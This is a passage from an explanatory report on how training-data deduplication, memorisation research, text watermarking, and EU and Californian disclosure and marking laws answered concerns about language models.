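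The searches found a lot of duplicate text that C4's makers had missed in their simpler deduplication. One 61-word sentence about wedding decorations appeared 61,036 times. Exact repeats made up 7% of the tokens in C4 and 19% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles.

### Ten times less copying, and no worse a model

Lee and colleagues then trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters each: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without exact repeats. Each model generated 100,000 texts. The table shows the share of tokens that belonged to a copied passage of at least 50 tokens.

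| Training data | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicates removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Exact repeats removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Deduplication made copying between 6 and 14 times rarer, depending on the method and the length of training. It did not make the models worse at predicting new text, and in some cases it lowered their perplexity by up to 10%. The deduplicated datasets were also up to 19% smaller, so training took less computation. Evaluation became more reliable too, because almost 5% of the C4 documents reserved for testing had a near-duplicate in the original training data.

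A developer could therefore justify deduplication without caring about privacy. Lee and colleagues reported "no observed disadvantages", although they acknowledged not studying the negative consequences. One possible disadvantage is that deleting repeated text could remove an author's name but leave the author's words, because the same credit line may appear on many pages.

Kandpal and colleagues reported that deduplication reduced copying 20-fold, and Carlini and colleagues reported a threefold reduction. The two estimates are not independent, because both teams tested models that Lee and colleagues had trained. Kandpal and colleagues counted distinct copied passages of 400 characters. Carlini and colleagues looked at passages with fewer than 35 copies in the original C4, and found that the model trained on that dataset had memorised 3.6% of them and the model trained without exact repeats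 1.2%. They found no benefit for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because the search for repeats had missed many slightly different versions.

### What deduplication leaves behind

Deduplication helped less with Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI trained one set of models on the Pile and another on a deduplicated version. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that the models trained on the deduplicated version had memorised only slightly less of their data.

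They suggest that extra training offset the benefit, since the deduplicated models went through their smaller dataset one and a half times, but this is probably only part of the explanation. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly triples the amount of training text a model outputs. At that rate, an extra half pass would not quite double that amount, too little to cancel a tenfold reduction. How memorisation was measured may matter more. Biderman and colleagues tested passages from throughout the training data, while Lee and colleagues counted what models produced unprompted, which gives more weight to the most repeated text.

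Near-duplicates also contribute to memorisation. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, inserted invented 100-token passages into training data, along with altered copies. When they replaced 10 of the 100 tokens, each altered copy contributed 60% to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy. When they replaced half the tokens, each contributed 13% to 19% as much.

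They also searched SlimPajama, a dataset whose makers had already removed near-duplicate documents. A passage with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, another 3,000 copies that differed by about 10%. If each near-copy counts for 0.6 of an exact copy, those 3,000 are equivalent to 1,800 exact copies. Deleting every exact repeat would then remove only about a third of the total effect on memorisation. This estimate assumes that the effects add up, and few passages have 1,000 copies, but it shows how a search for exact repeats can miss most of the problem.

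Writers can hide "copyright traps", repeated passages of invented text, in their work to detect later whether a company trained a model on it. Ordinary deduplication protects people from leaks, but it can also delete these traps. *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) therefore proposed using near-duplicates, with a few words varied in each copy, and found that the traps worked almost as well.

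Computing limits let more repeats through. *Olmo 3* (2025) ran MinHash separately on 32 parts of its dataset. If documents were assigned to parts at random, two near-duplicates had only a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same part, though a group of 10,000 would still shrink to about 32, one per part. FineWeb, another widely used dataset, was deduplicated separately within each of its web snapshots. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) searched its manufacturing pages for duplicates across snapshots and for pages with similar meaning, and removed about 80% of the pages.

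Duplicates can also enter later, when a company fine-tunes a pretrained model on its own data. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) examined fine-tuning in three small models. When the new data contained many duplicates, they largely explained what the models memorised. The datasets included emails from the energy company Enron and people's conversations with chatbots. A careful search for duplicates before pretraining would not have protected the people in them, because this data was added afterwards.

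### Text that appears only a few times

Deduplication helps least with information that appears only once, such as a leaked medical record. Lee and colleagues wrote that it is "not sufficient" for bank passwords and medical records, which should never be in training data. In the *Hubble* experiments, Wei and colleagues found that larger models memorise text after fewer repetitions. When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion tokens of training text, the eight-billion-parameter model could almost always supply a missing personal detail if given most of the others. It did much worse when given only the person's name.

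Rewording training text doesn't reliably protect people either. When Wei and colleagues trained models on several paraphrases of each biography, the models could still give the person's details. Shilov and colleagues found that memorisation depends mainly on shared words and much less on shared meaning, but they tested memory for wording rather than for facts. Memory for facts usually matters more for privacy, since a home address is private however it is phrased.

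Wei and colleagues also recommend diluting sensitive text in a larger training set and placing it early in training. The same number of copies led to less memorisation in 500 billion tokens of training text than in 100 billion. A one-billion-parameter model that was given the inserted texts only in the first quarter of training no longer reproduced them at the end.

Dilution takes little extra work if a developer already plans to use more data, but using a larger model can cancel the reduction in memorisation. The advice on when to place sensitive text in training is less settled. Biderman and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that a passage's position in training made no difference to memorisation in Pythia. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) cites another study that found the least memorisation in the middle of training. In any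 case, a developer that can identify sensitive text well enough to move it could usually delete it instead.

### Copied logic in computer code

Language models, like programmers, can rewrite a function so that it shares almost no text with the original but does the same thing. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases in four open models. They selected functions containing logic that an owner might want to protect, and asked each model to complete them from their opening lines. An AI agent then ran the original and the model's version on about ten inputs and compared the results.

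Two versions of a function may behave alike because there is only one sensible way to write it. The team therefore also tested a reference model that had not been through the relevant training, and counted only functions that this model failed to reproduce. Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the selected functions passed the test without closely matching the original text. A text search would have missed more than 90% of all the functions that the agent's comparison flagged.

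These percentages come from functions chosen for their sensitivity, so they don't apply to code in general. Functions with many similar versions in the training data were more likely to be memorised, which suggests deduplicating by meaning as well as by wording. But that might also delete useful variety, since a model can learn more from ten different solutions to a problem than from one.

### Memorisation in copyright disputes

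Some models have memorised whole books. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes an earlier experiment in which Meta's Llama 3.1 70B reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel. Cooper distinguishes three questions that people often confuse: whether a model has stored a work, whether it will output the work, and whether the output could replace a purchase of the original.

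Cooper mainly criticises a 2026 paper, *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, which reported that models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books after further training. The paper counted any match of five or more words, while researchers normally require 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts also contained detailed summaries of the passages, which could reveal some of the wording. For a book of 300 excerpts, the method generated 30,000 texts and counted a word as reproduced if it fell within a match in any of them.

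Cooper co-authored rival measurements and so has a stake in the dispute, but the objection is sound. With 30,000 attempts, many five-word matches will occur by chance, and the paper had no control experiment to show how many. The paper also found copied passages hundreds of words long, which Cooper accepts as genuine. Cooper went public because people preparing lawsuits wanted to cite the headline figure.

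Courts have disagreed about whether a memorised work counts as a copy. In November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, holding that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models were reproductions under copyright law. In the same month the High Court in London held, in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, that an image generator was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures. In June 2025 an American judge gave memorisation little weight in *Kadrey v. Meta* because tests had extracted no more than about 50 words from any of the plaintiffs' books.

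The difference affects which remedy a developer needs. If the infringing copy is inside the model, as the Munich court held, blocking the lyrics in the output doesn't remove it. The developer would have to prevent the memorisation, for example by deduplicating the lyrics in the training data or leaving them out. If only the output infringes, a good filter might be enough.

### Why developers deduplicate

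*Beyond the Black Box*, a survey by Gan, Ren and colleagues (2026), describes deduplication as now standard practice and credits it with improving models and reducing word-for-word memorisation. Developers mostly say they do it for quality. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) calls deduplication "critical to corpus quality" and cites Lee and colleagues. The Index team extended Lee and colleagues' published software and found a drop-down menu of month names that occurred 156,000 times in a public web archive. The *Olmo 3* team used a suffix array to remove "repeated boilerplate text". Huang also gives dataset quality as the aim in *Improve MinHashLSH for deduplication on large scale dataset*, an account of a 2025 internship on a Japanese company's pretraining team.

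The way developers run and test deduplication fits this motive. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes searching for duplicates across the whole pretraining mixture and accepting some mistaken deletions in return for speed and for catching more repeats. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares methods by how accurately the resulting models perform standard tasks. A developer worried mainly about privacy would also want to know how much personal information each model reveals.

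The privacy warning's influence on the research is documented. Lee and colleagues cite the 2020 work and measure memorised output. Lee and Carlini worked on both papers, and Carlini also wrote the suffix-array program that other developers later adapted. Kandpal and colleagues give privacy as their purpose in their title. *Stochastic Parrots* has a smaller documented role, since Lee and colleagues cite it on bias in training data and the environmental impact of training. Lee and colleagues' paper came out several months before Weidinger and colleagues' taxonomy, so the taxonomy can't have prompted it.

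The 2020 privacy warning may have encouraged developers to adopt deduplication, but this is unproven. OpenAI had removed near-duplicates from GPT-3's training data before the warning appeared, and the makers of C4 had removed repeated text too, which suggests that the practice developed independently. The later research gave developers better tools and evidence that thorough deduplication was worthwhile, but they would probably have moved in the same direction without the privacy argument.

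Developers' response to differential privacy, another remedy, supports this view. The method adds noise during training to limit how much any one record can affect the model. It is designed to protect a record that appears only once, which deduplication protects least. But it makes training slower and models worse, and Biderman and colleagues say this makes it unpopular with people who train large models. Developers mostly passed it over, while they widely adopted deduplication, which improved their models.

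## Writing a legal duty from a harm: the labelling of machine-made text

Developers deduplicate their training data because doing so improves their models. Marking text as machine-made does not improve them, and it may drive away customers who would rather hide their use of a chatbot. In 2021 Bender and colleagues asked whether watermarks might limit the harms of language models. Five years later, EU law requires companies to mark generated text, while California requires marks on generated pictures, video and sound but not on text. To get that far, engineers had to find a way to mark plain text, and legislators had to write a duty precise enough for a court to tell when a company had broken it.

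### From a complaint to a duty

Behind the question about watermarks lay the complaint that models can flood public debate with text nobody answers for. A legislature can't enact that sentence, because it leaves open all six parts of an enforceable duty:

- Who must act. One company trains the model, another builds a chatbot on it, a user types the request and a website publishes the result.
- What triggers the duty. "Flood" suggests a quantity, but a law needs an event, such as generating a text or publishing it. Someone must also decide whether correcting a user's spelling counts.
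- What the responsible party must do. A company could show a visible label, hide a mark in the text or keep a log of its outputs. A publisher could name a person who takes responsibility.
- What proves compliance. A company can easily show that its software adds a mark. It is much harder to show that the mark survives after people copy and edit the text.
- Who checks. Readers cannot see a hidden mark, so somebody needs a detector and permission to use it.
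- What follows a breach. A fine for each text could ruin a company that generates billions of them, while a small fixed fine might cost less than complying.

Suppose a law orders news sites to label every machine-written article. To punish a site that ignores the law, an inspector has to prove that a machine wrote an unlabelled article, which is very difficult unless the generator left a mark. A labelling duty on publishers therefore works better alongside a duty on the companies that run the generators to mark their output.

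The complaint is also about accountability, and a mark shows only that a machine wrote the text. A candidate who learns that a machine wrote a false article about her still doesn't know whom to sue.

### How a statistical watermark works

An image file can carry a signed record of where it came from. Text loses any such record as soon as someone pastes it into an email, so the mark has to lie in the choice of words. Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known way to do this in 2023. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) describes the scheme, which has four steps:

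1. Before each token, the program uses a secret key and the preceding text to pick a fixed share of the vocabulary, called the green list. The choice looks random to anyone without the key.
2. It adds a bias, δ, to the model's scores for the green tokens, which makes them more likely.
3. It draws the next token as usual, then makes a new green list for the one after.
4. Later, a detector with the key reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens.

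If the green tokens together had probability p before step 2, they now have probability:

p′ = p × e^δ ÷ (p × e^δ + 1 − p)

With p = 0.25 and δ = 0.9, the probability rises to 45%. But if the model assigns 99% probability to a token that is not green, the same bias raises the green tokens' share only from 1% to 2.4%. The mark is therefore weaker in quotations or computer code, where few words would fit, than in text where many would.

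A person who writes without the key will use green tokens only about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures the excess with a standard score, which *Detection-Efficient Watermarking for Vision–Language Agents via Risk-Constrained Strength Allocation* (2026) also uses:

z = (k − gT) ÷ √(Tg(1 − g))

Here T is the number of tokens, g is the share of the vocabulary on each green list and k is the number of green tokens in the text. For a text of 200 tokens, about 150 words, with g = 0.25, the number of green tokens expected by chance is 50 (0.25 × 200), with a standard deviation of 6.12 (√37.5). If the detector counts 90, 40 more than expected, the score is about 6.5 (40 ÷ 6.12).

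Under a normal distribution, an unmarked text would score that high about once in 30 billion times. But the normal distribution only approximates the count of green tokens. An exact calculation, which still treats the tokens as independent, gives about once in 1.5 billion. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) also warns that the z-score produces more false alarms than its formula predicts.

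At 6.5 the difference hardly matters, but it does at lower thresholds, which catch more marked texts. If the detector flags every 200-token text that scores above 4, the approximation gives about 32 false alarms per million human-written texts, and the exact calculation gives about 60. A university that uses a detector to accuse students should know which figure it is relying on.

### Twenty million chatbot answers

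Google DeepMind built a text watermark called SynthID-Text into the Gemini chatbot in 2024. It chooses words through several rounds of a tournament with secret scores, instead of using one green list. According to Axios' *Google DeepMind open sources its AI text watermarking tool* (2024), the researchers compared how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to watermarked and unwatermarked responses, using about 20 million responses in total. In their paper in *Nature*, they reported that the rates differed by a few hundredths of a percentage point, which chance could explain.

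This is good evidence that a company can mark text at scale without annoying its users, but not that the mark reduces deception. The ratings don't measure what happens after someone edits an answer and posts it elsewhere.

*Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) notes one limit, which is that a detector needs a long enough stretch of marked text. In the example above, 45% of the tokens were green. A 40-token comment with the same share has 18 green tokens and scores 2.9, below the threshold of 4. At that share, a text needs about 75 tokens to reach the threshold.

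Rewriting weakens the mark too, since people choose their replacement words without the key. If edits reduce the count in the 200-token text from 90 to 65, the score falls from 6.5 to 2.4. A user can also avoid the mark by choosing a model that doesn't add one, and a detector can find only the marks it has the key for. A low score is therefore poor evidence that a human wrote the text.

Watermarks are still useful against people who don't try to avoid them. Suppose 60% of the machine-made articles on a subject come from chatbots that add a watermark, and detectors recognise half of those after editing. The detectors would find 30% of the machine-made articles, which might be enough to reveal that large numbers are being published but not enough to stop them.

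### The EU's marking duty

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the main duty on providers of AI systems. Under Article 50(2), a provider whose system generates text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. The method must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technically feasible. The duty does not cover tools that only assist with standard editing.

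The labelling duty took effect on 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains, so the duty now covers them too. An amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave them the extra four months. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the law's publication to 24 July, nine days before the original deadline.

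An engineer can't tell from the word "robust" what to build. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted by independent experts, gives more detail. For images, audio, video and documents that can carry metadata, it generally requires two layers of marking: a digitally signed record and a hidden watermark. Plain text cannot carry the record, so a watermark alone is enough. The code exempts "very short text" but requires a watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens. It states that the watermark may be less reliable in such text than in much longer text, and that a provider may compensate by restricting the detector to verified experts.

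The first draft, from December 2025, had left open how to treat short texts and software code. The European Commission's *Prima bozza del Codice di condotta sulla trasparenza* (2025) gave as the reason that marking such content would reduce its quality. The arithmetic supports some exemption for short text, but an exemption leaves a large gap, because people argue online mostly in short comments, and thousands of 40-token comments could distort a debate as much as a few long articles.

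The code is voluntary. The European Commission and the AI Board, a body of member states' representatives, had judged it adequate by the end of July 2026, when, according to the Commission, about 190 companies and organisations had signed it. Signatories can rely on its measures to demonstrate compliance, although the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Other companies have to persuade national market surveillance authorities that their own methods are adequate. Until recognised benchmarks exist, a signatory can offer its own documented tests as proof, and the authorities may review them.

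According to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* (2026), the first draft of the code would have required model makers who signed it to build in a mark, but the final code only encourages them to do so, because Article 50 applies to systems rather than models. This matters for open-weight models, which users can run without any company's chatbot. The law firm also asks who is liable if someone spreads a deepfake on social media after removing its robust mark. The code doesn't settle how the provider, the platform and the person who removed the mark would share responsibility.

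Article 50(4) comes closest to addressing the original complaint about "text nobody answers for". Organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose its origin, unless a person has reviewed the text and somebody holds editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish a machine-drafted report without a label if an editor reviews it and takes responsibility for it. This rule fits the complaint better than a watermark does, but it relies on publishers who are honest or easy to find.

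The AI Act gives misinformation, manipulation at scale and fraud among its reasons for marking machine-made text. These overlap with the concerns in *Stochastic Parrots*, but the Act does not credit the paper for them, so the paper's influence on the marking duty is plausible but undocumented.

### California's disclosure law

California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and has since amended it twice. The first amendment, signed in October 2025, moved the law's start date from January to August 2026, according to Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025). Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026) reports that the new date was meant to coincide with the EU's. The second amendment, SB 1000, rewrote much of the law on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect.

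The law requires a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) lists the disclosure's contents: the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. Providers must also offer a free tool that reads the disclosure. SB 1000 extended these duties from systems with more than a million monthly users to any generative system that the public in California can use.

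TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that the Act's definition of a covered system includes text generators, but its duties don't apply to the text they produce. The harms that legislators had in mind may explain this. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000 (Becker)* (2026) describes fake nude pictures of schoolchildren, a false recording of a Slovak candidate, and a company in Hong Kong that lost $25.6 million after scammers impersonated colleagues on a video call. A mark on pictures and sound suits these cases, whereas a law written out of concern about mass-produced comments would have covered text.

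| Part of the duty | EU, Article 50(2) | California, after SB 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must act | Providers of generative AI systems | Producers of generative systems open to the public in California |
| Trigger | The system generates or manipulates text, images, audio or video | The system creates or alters images, audio or video, beyond minor changes such as cropping |
| Required action | A machine-readable mark that others can detect | A hidden disclosure and a free tool to read it |
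| Proof | Following the code, or evidence that another method is adequate | A disclosure that the tool can read and that is very hard to remove |
| Who enforces | Market surveillance authorities | Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

The EU penalty figure comes from guidance by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation, and the Californian one from the California Legislature's *SB 1000* analysis. A company with worldwide sales of €10 billion would risk a fine of up to €300 million in the EU. In California, one violation lasting a year would cost it $1.8 million, though the Californian total could be far higher if a court treated every unmarked picture as a separate violation.

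SB 1000 also removed a duty to offer users a visible label. Josh Becker, the state senator who wrote the bill, argued that visible labels lead people to assume anything unlabelled is authentic. That is a real danger while many models add no mark, but hidden disclosures help only people who look for them. An earlier amendment addresses this by requiring large platforms, from January 2027, to read the disclosures and show users the result.

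A provider can license its technology to a company that removes the disclosure. If the provider knows that an identifiable licensee has done so, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. If notified, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. But providers need not look for violations, so one that doesn't check may never have to act. California has also banned deleting digital watermarks, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

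### From a list of risks to a set of measures

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, starts from a list of dangers, whereas each of the marking laws starts from one kind of deception. The Code helps companies comply with the AI Act's duties for models that can serve many purposes. One chapter contains a documentation form and another covers copyright. The third, on safety and security, applies only to the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

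The safety chapter names four risks that a company must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each one, the company follows the same sequence:

1. Describe scenarios in which the model could cause the harm.
2. Test the model's relevant abilities and estimate the risk.
3. Compare the result with limits that the company set in advance.
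4. Add safeguards, or hold back the model if the risk is still unacceptable.
5. Report the tests and the reasoning to the EU's AI Office, and report serious incidents after release.

To address the concern that "models may help people manipulate the public", the company has to produce a scenario, a test, a limit and a report, and the AI Office can question each of them. Signing is voluntary, as with the marking code, but the underlying duties are mandatory, and breaking them can lead to the same maximum fine as breaking Article 50.

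The third step is the weakest, because each company proposes its own limits. A company could choose a lenient limit and then show convincingly that its model meets it. The code requires companies to justify their limits, but how well this works depends largely on whether the AI Office has the expertise and will to reject a poor justification.

### From an expert report to SB 53

California took another route to a similar law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced models, and asked a group of academics for advice. Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes led the group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. It recommended more safety disclosure by developers, legal protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation of models and a public body to collect incident reports.

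Newsom signed SB 53 three months later. Bloomberg Law's *Newsom Signs First-in-US AI Safety Disclosure Requirements* (2025) reports that it covers developers whose models use more than a set amount of computing power, and requires more detailed disclosures from those with annual revenues above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. The Governor of California (2025) announced that developers and the public could report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and that the Attorney General could seek civil penalties. The law also protects whistleblowers.

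The governor announced the law as responsive to the report's recommendations, so the report's influence is documented. That influence was selective, since SB 53 does not require the outside evaluation that the experts favoured, although an earlier version of the bill included independent audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry.

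Without audits, California depends largely on what companies disclose and whistleblowers reveal. In 2026, two further laws, AB 1405 and SB 813, set up a state framework for AI auditors and independent verification organisations. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) notes that Connecticut and Virginia already had such laws. Recognising auditors makes competent checks possible, but someone still has to require developers to undergo them.

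### How much evidence should come first

Newsom wrote in his veto message that AI regulation must be based on empirical evidence and science. Most people would accept that principle, but they disagree about how much evidence a legislature needs before it acts.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks. Developers hold much of the relevant evidence, and without a legal duty they may not collect or share it. Casper and colleagues note that tobacco companies around 1965 and fossil fuel companies around 1985 used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They conclude that regulation should first aim to help people find and study risks. They propose 15 goals for doing so and find room for improvement in Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, the UK and the US.

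Certainty is the wrong standard for adopting a rule. Suppose a rule costs $10 million a year and would prevent $100 million of harm a year if a suspected danger is real. The rule is worth having if the danger is more than 10% likely to be real. A legislature that insists on 90% confidence would reject the rule at a 50% chance, even though its expected net benefit would then be $40 million a year.

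Those who want stronger evidence first can reply that the calculation leaves out the cost of a badly designed rule. California's labelling law is an example. Becker explained that the leading methods of recording content's origin no longer matched the law's descriptions, and the legislature had to revise the law within weeks of it taking effect. Companies that had already built the detection tool and the optional label then had to change them. Tobacco and fossil fuels are also selective precedents, because the danger proved real in both cases. A fair test would include false alarms and the rules that stayed in force after them.

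Bommasani, Li, Cuéllar and Chayes, who worked on the California report, are closer to Casper and colleagues than the dispute suggests. Their report also drew lessons from tobacco and energy companies. In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025), they and others argued that evidence should inform policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. Both groups can therefore support incident reports, protection for whistleblowers and access for outside researchers. They will find it harder to agree on rules that restrict a product before such evidence exists.

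One way to decide how much evidence a rule needs is to consider the consequences of getting it wrong. A duty to report incidents is inexpensive and easy to repeal, so a plausible risk is reason enough to adopt it. A ban on a useful product needs stronger evidence, unless waiting could allow irreversible harm. Starting with disclosure is risky, though, because a company can comply with every reporting duty and then cite the new law as a reason not to pass a stricter one.

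A marking duty falls between a reporting duty and a ban, because it leaves the product on sale but requires engineering work. Nobody yet knows how much marking reduces deception. Researchers could find out fairly cheaply with a randomized trial that shows groups the same news feed with or without disclosures and measures which false stories they believe. California asks providers to collect users' comments on their verification tools, but such comments are much weaker evidence. The EU is better placed to get strong evidence, because its AI Office plans to review the marking code at least every two years and could commission a trial before the first review.

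## Undocumented data and energy use: from recommendation to disclosure duty

A disclosure duty requires a company to publish some facts about its model but not to change the model. Outsiders can use those facts to object, sue or buy from another company. This kind of remedy fits two complaints in *Stochastic Parrots*, that developers trained models on undocumented text and that they seldom reported how much energy the training used. By late 2026 the EU had disclosure duties on both subjects and California had one on data. Both jurisdictions require much less than the critics wanted, and the EU's figures on the energy use of individual models don't have to be made public.

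### Data statements, datasheets and model cards

Before Bender and colleagues wrote their paper, some of them had already helped design ways to document datasets. Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in 2018. A data statement records why the collectors chose the texts, which varieties of a language they contain, and who the speakers and annotators were. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets the same year, borrowing the idea from electronics, where manufacturers supply a specification sheet with each component. A datasheet covers a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, cleaning, uses and upkeep, including whether the people in the data consented.

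Model cards, which Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed in 2019, describe the trained model. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) lists the standard fields, which include the developer, date, version, licence, training details, intended uses and performance measures. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted the cards to report performance separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide a high error rate for one group.

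The table shows the main entries in Meta's card for Llama 4, a pair of models it released in April 2025.

| Field | Entry for Llama 4 |
|---|---|
| Versions | Scout (109 billion parameters) and Maverick (400 billion) |
| Licence | Meta's own community licence |
| Intended use | Commercial and research use in several languages, including chat and questions about images |
| Training data | About 40 trillion tokens for Scout and 22 trillion for Maverick, from public data, licensed data and Meta's services, including public Facebook and Instagram posts |
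| Latest data | August 2024 |
| Computation | 7.38 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips |
| Emissions from training | 1,999 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, or zero after counting purchases of clean electricity |
| Evaluation | Scores on standard tests |

This card is fuller than most, but it leaves out much of what a datasheet would contain. Someone who posts publicly on Instagram can learn that Meta trained on such posts, but not whether it used theirs. The card doesn't name the licensed datasets or give the share of text in each language.

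### What developers fill in

Many developers share their models on Hugging Face, which hosts a card for each one. *What's documented in AI?* (2024) searched 32,111 of these cards for keywords. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) checked about 98,000 models for the information needed in an "AI bill of materials", a machine-readable list of a system's components.

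| Information | *What's documented in AI?* | *A Large-Scale Measurement* |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% have a section on it | 39.4% name a dataset |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 16.7% |
| Environment | 2.0% mention emissions | 0.02% give energy use |

The gap in the first row probably comes from different definitions, since a section on training can list technical settings without naming any data. The last figure represents only 19 models. Hugging Face had created a field for emissions, with space for the source of the estimate and the place of training, but many authors did not fill it in properly, according to *The Hidden AI Race* (2025).

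The percentages depend heavily on the sample and the method. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found evaluation metrics in more than 90 of 100 cards, while the keyword search found an evaluation section in only 15.4%. The study of 98,000 models recorded no intended use for any of them, probably because its software missed the entries. Still, all three studies found large gaps in the information that might discourage someone from using a model. In the *Atlas* sample, more than 80% of the cards had nothing on interpretability, or how far people can explain the model's decisions.

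Most models on Hugging Face are small, so these figures reveal little about the companies whose models reach millions of people. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers those companies. It scores each one on how many of 100 pieces of information it discloses about its flagship model. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 13 companies averaged 41 out of 100.

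The companies scored lowest on training data. They averaged 15% on its basic properties, such as size and mix of languages, and eight of the 13 scored zero. They averaged 31% on how they acquired the data, and only IBM named its sources of licensed data. In contrast, they averaged 69% on their acceptable-use rules, which also protect the company.

The average had been 58 the year before, but this fall overstates the change because the researchers left only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. Companies' responses are better evidence that transparency declined. The share that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Some companies also stopped publishing facts they had published before.

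Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits as one reason for the secrecy. A company that lists its sources may give evidence to the people suing it. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. But IBM scored 95, so companies have some choice. IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may ask harder questions about data than users of a free chatbot, so its example might not apply to consumer companies.

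### Europe's public summary and private file

The index assessed flagship models as of May 2025, before the new duties applied, so it provides a baseline for the laws and cannot show whether they worked. The EU's came first. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content. They have to follow the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which asks for:

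- the amount of text, in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more
- the names of the largest public datasets
- whether the provider licensed data from rights holders
- the names of its web crawlers, the dates of collection and the top 10% of web domains by amount of content taken (smaller companies can list fewer)
- whether it used customers' data or text generated by other models
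- how it respected requests not to use a work, and how it removed illegal content.

The list of domains is the most useful item for an outsider, because the owner of a large website can check whether the site is on it. A photographer's small site will probably fall into the other 90%, so the photographer will learn nothing from the list. The size ranges are so coarse that the largest dataset in the middle range can be 10,000 times the size of the smallest.

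The European Commission designed the summary partly to help copyright holders exercise their rights, according to its *General FAQ*. This helps explain why the summary contains web domains and omits most of what a data statement would record about speakers and annotators.

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Template for the public summary of training content*, the duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and older models have until 2 August 2027. The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026. A provider that has not published a summary for a new model therefore already risks a fine, while a missing summary for an older model may still be lawful.

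Providers must also keep a more detailed technical file. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models includes a form for it, with fields for the model's design, the origin of its data, and the computation and energy used in training. Providers give some of this information to companies that build products on the model, and the rest to regulators who ask for it. Providers of open-source models don't have to keep the file unless their models pose systemic risk, but they must still publish the summary.

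### How California's bill lost its detail

California's AB 2013 began as something close to a datasheet requirement. In April 2024 it required "a description of each dataset", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). By June it required only "a high-level summary of the datasets", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013 (Irwin)* (2024). Industry groups still opposed it. TechNet wanted it to cover only high-risk systems, and the Chamber of Progress argued that disclosure could reveal business strategies. The final law, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2013* (2024), covers only generative AI.

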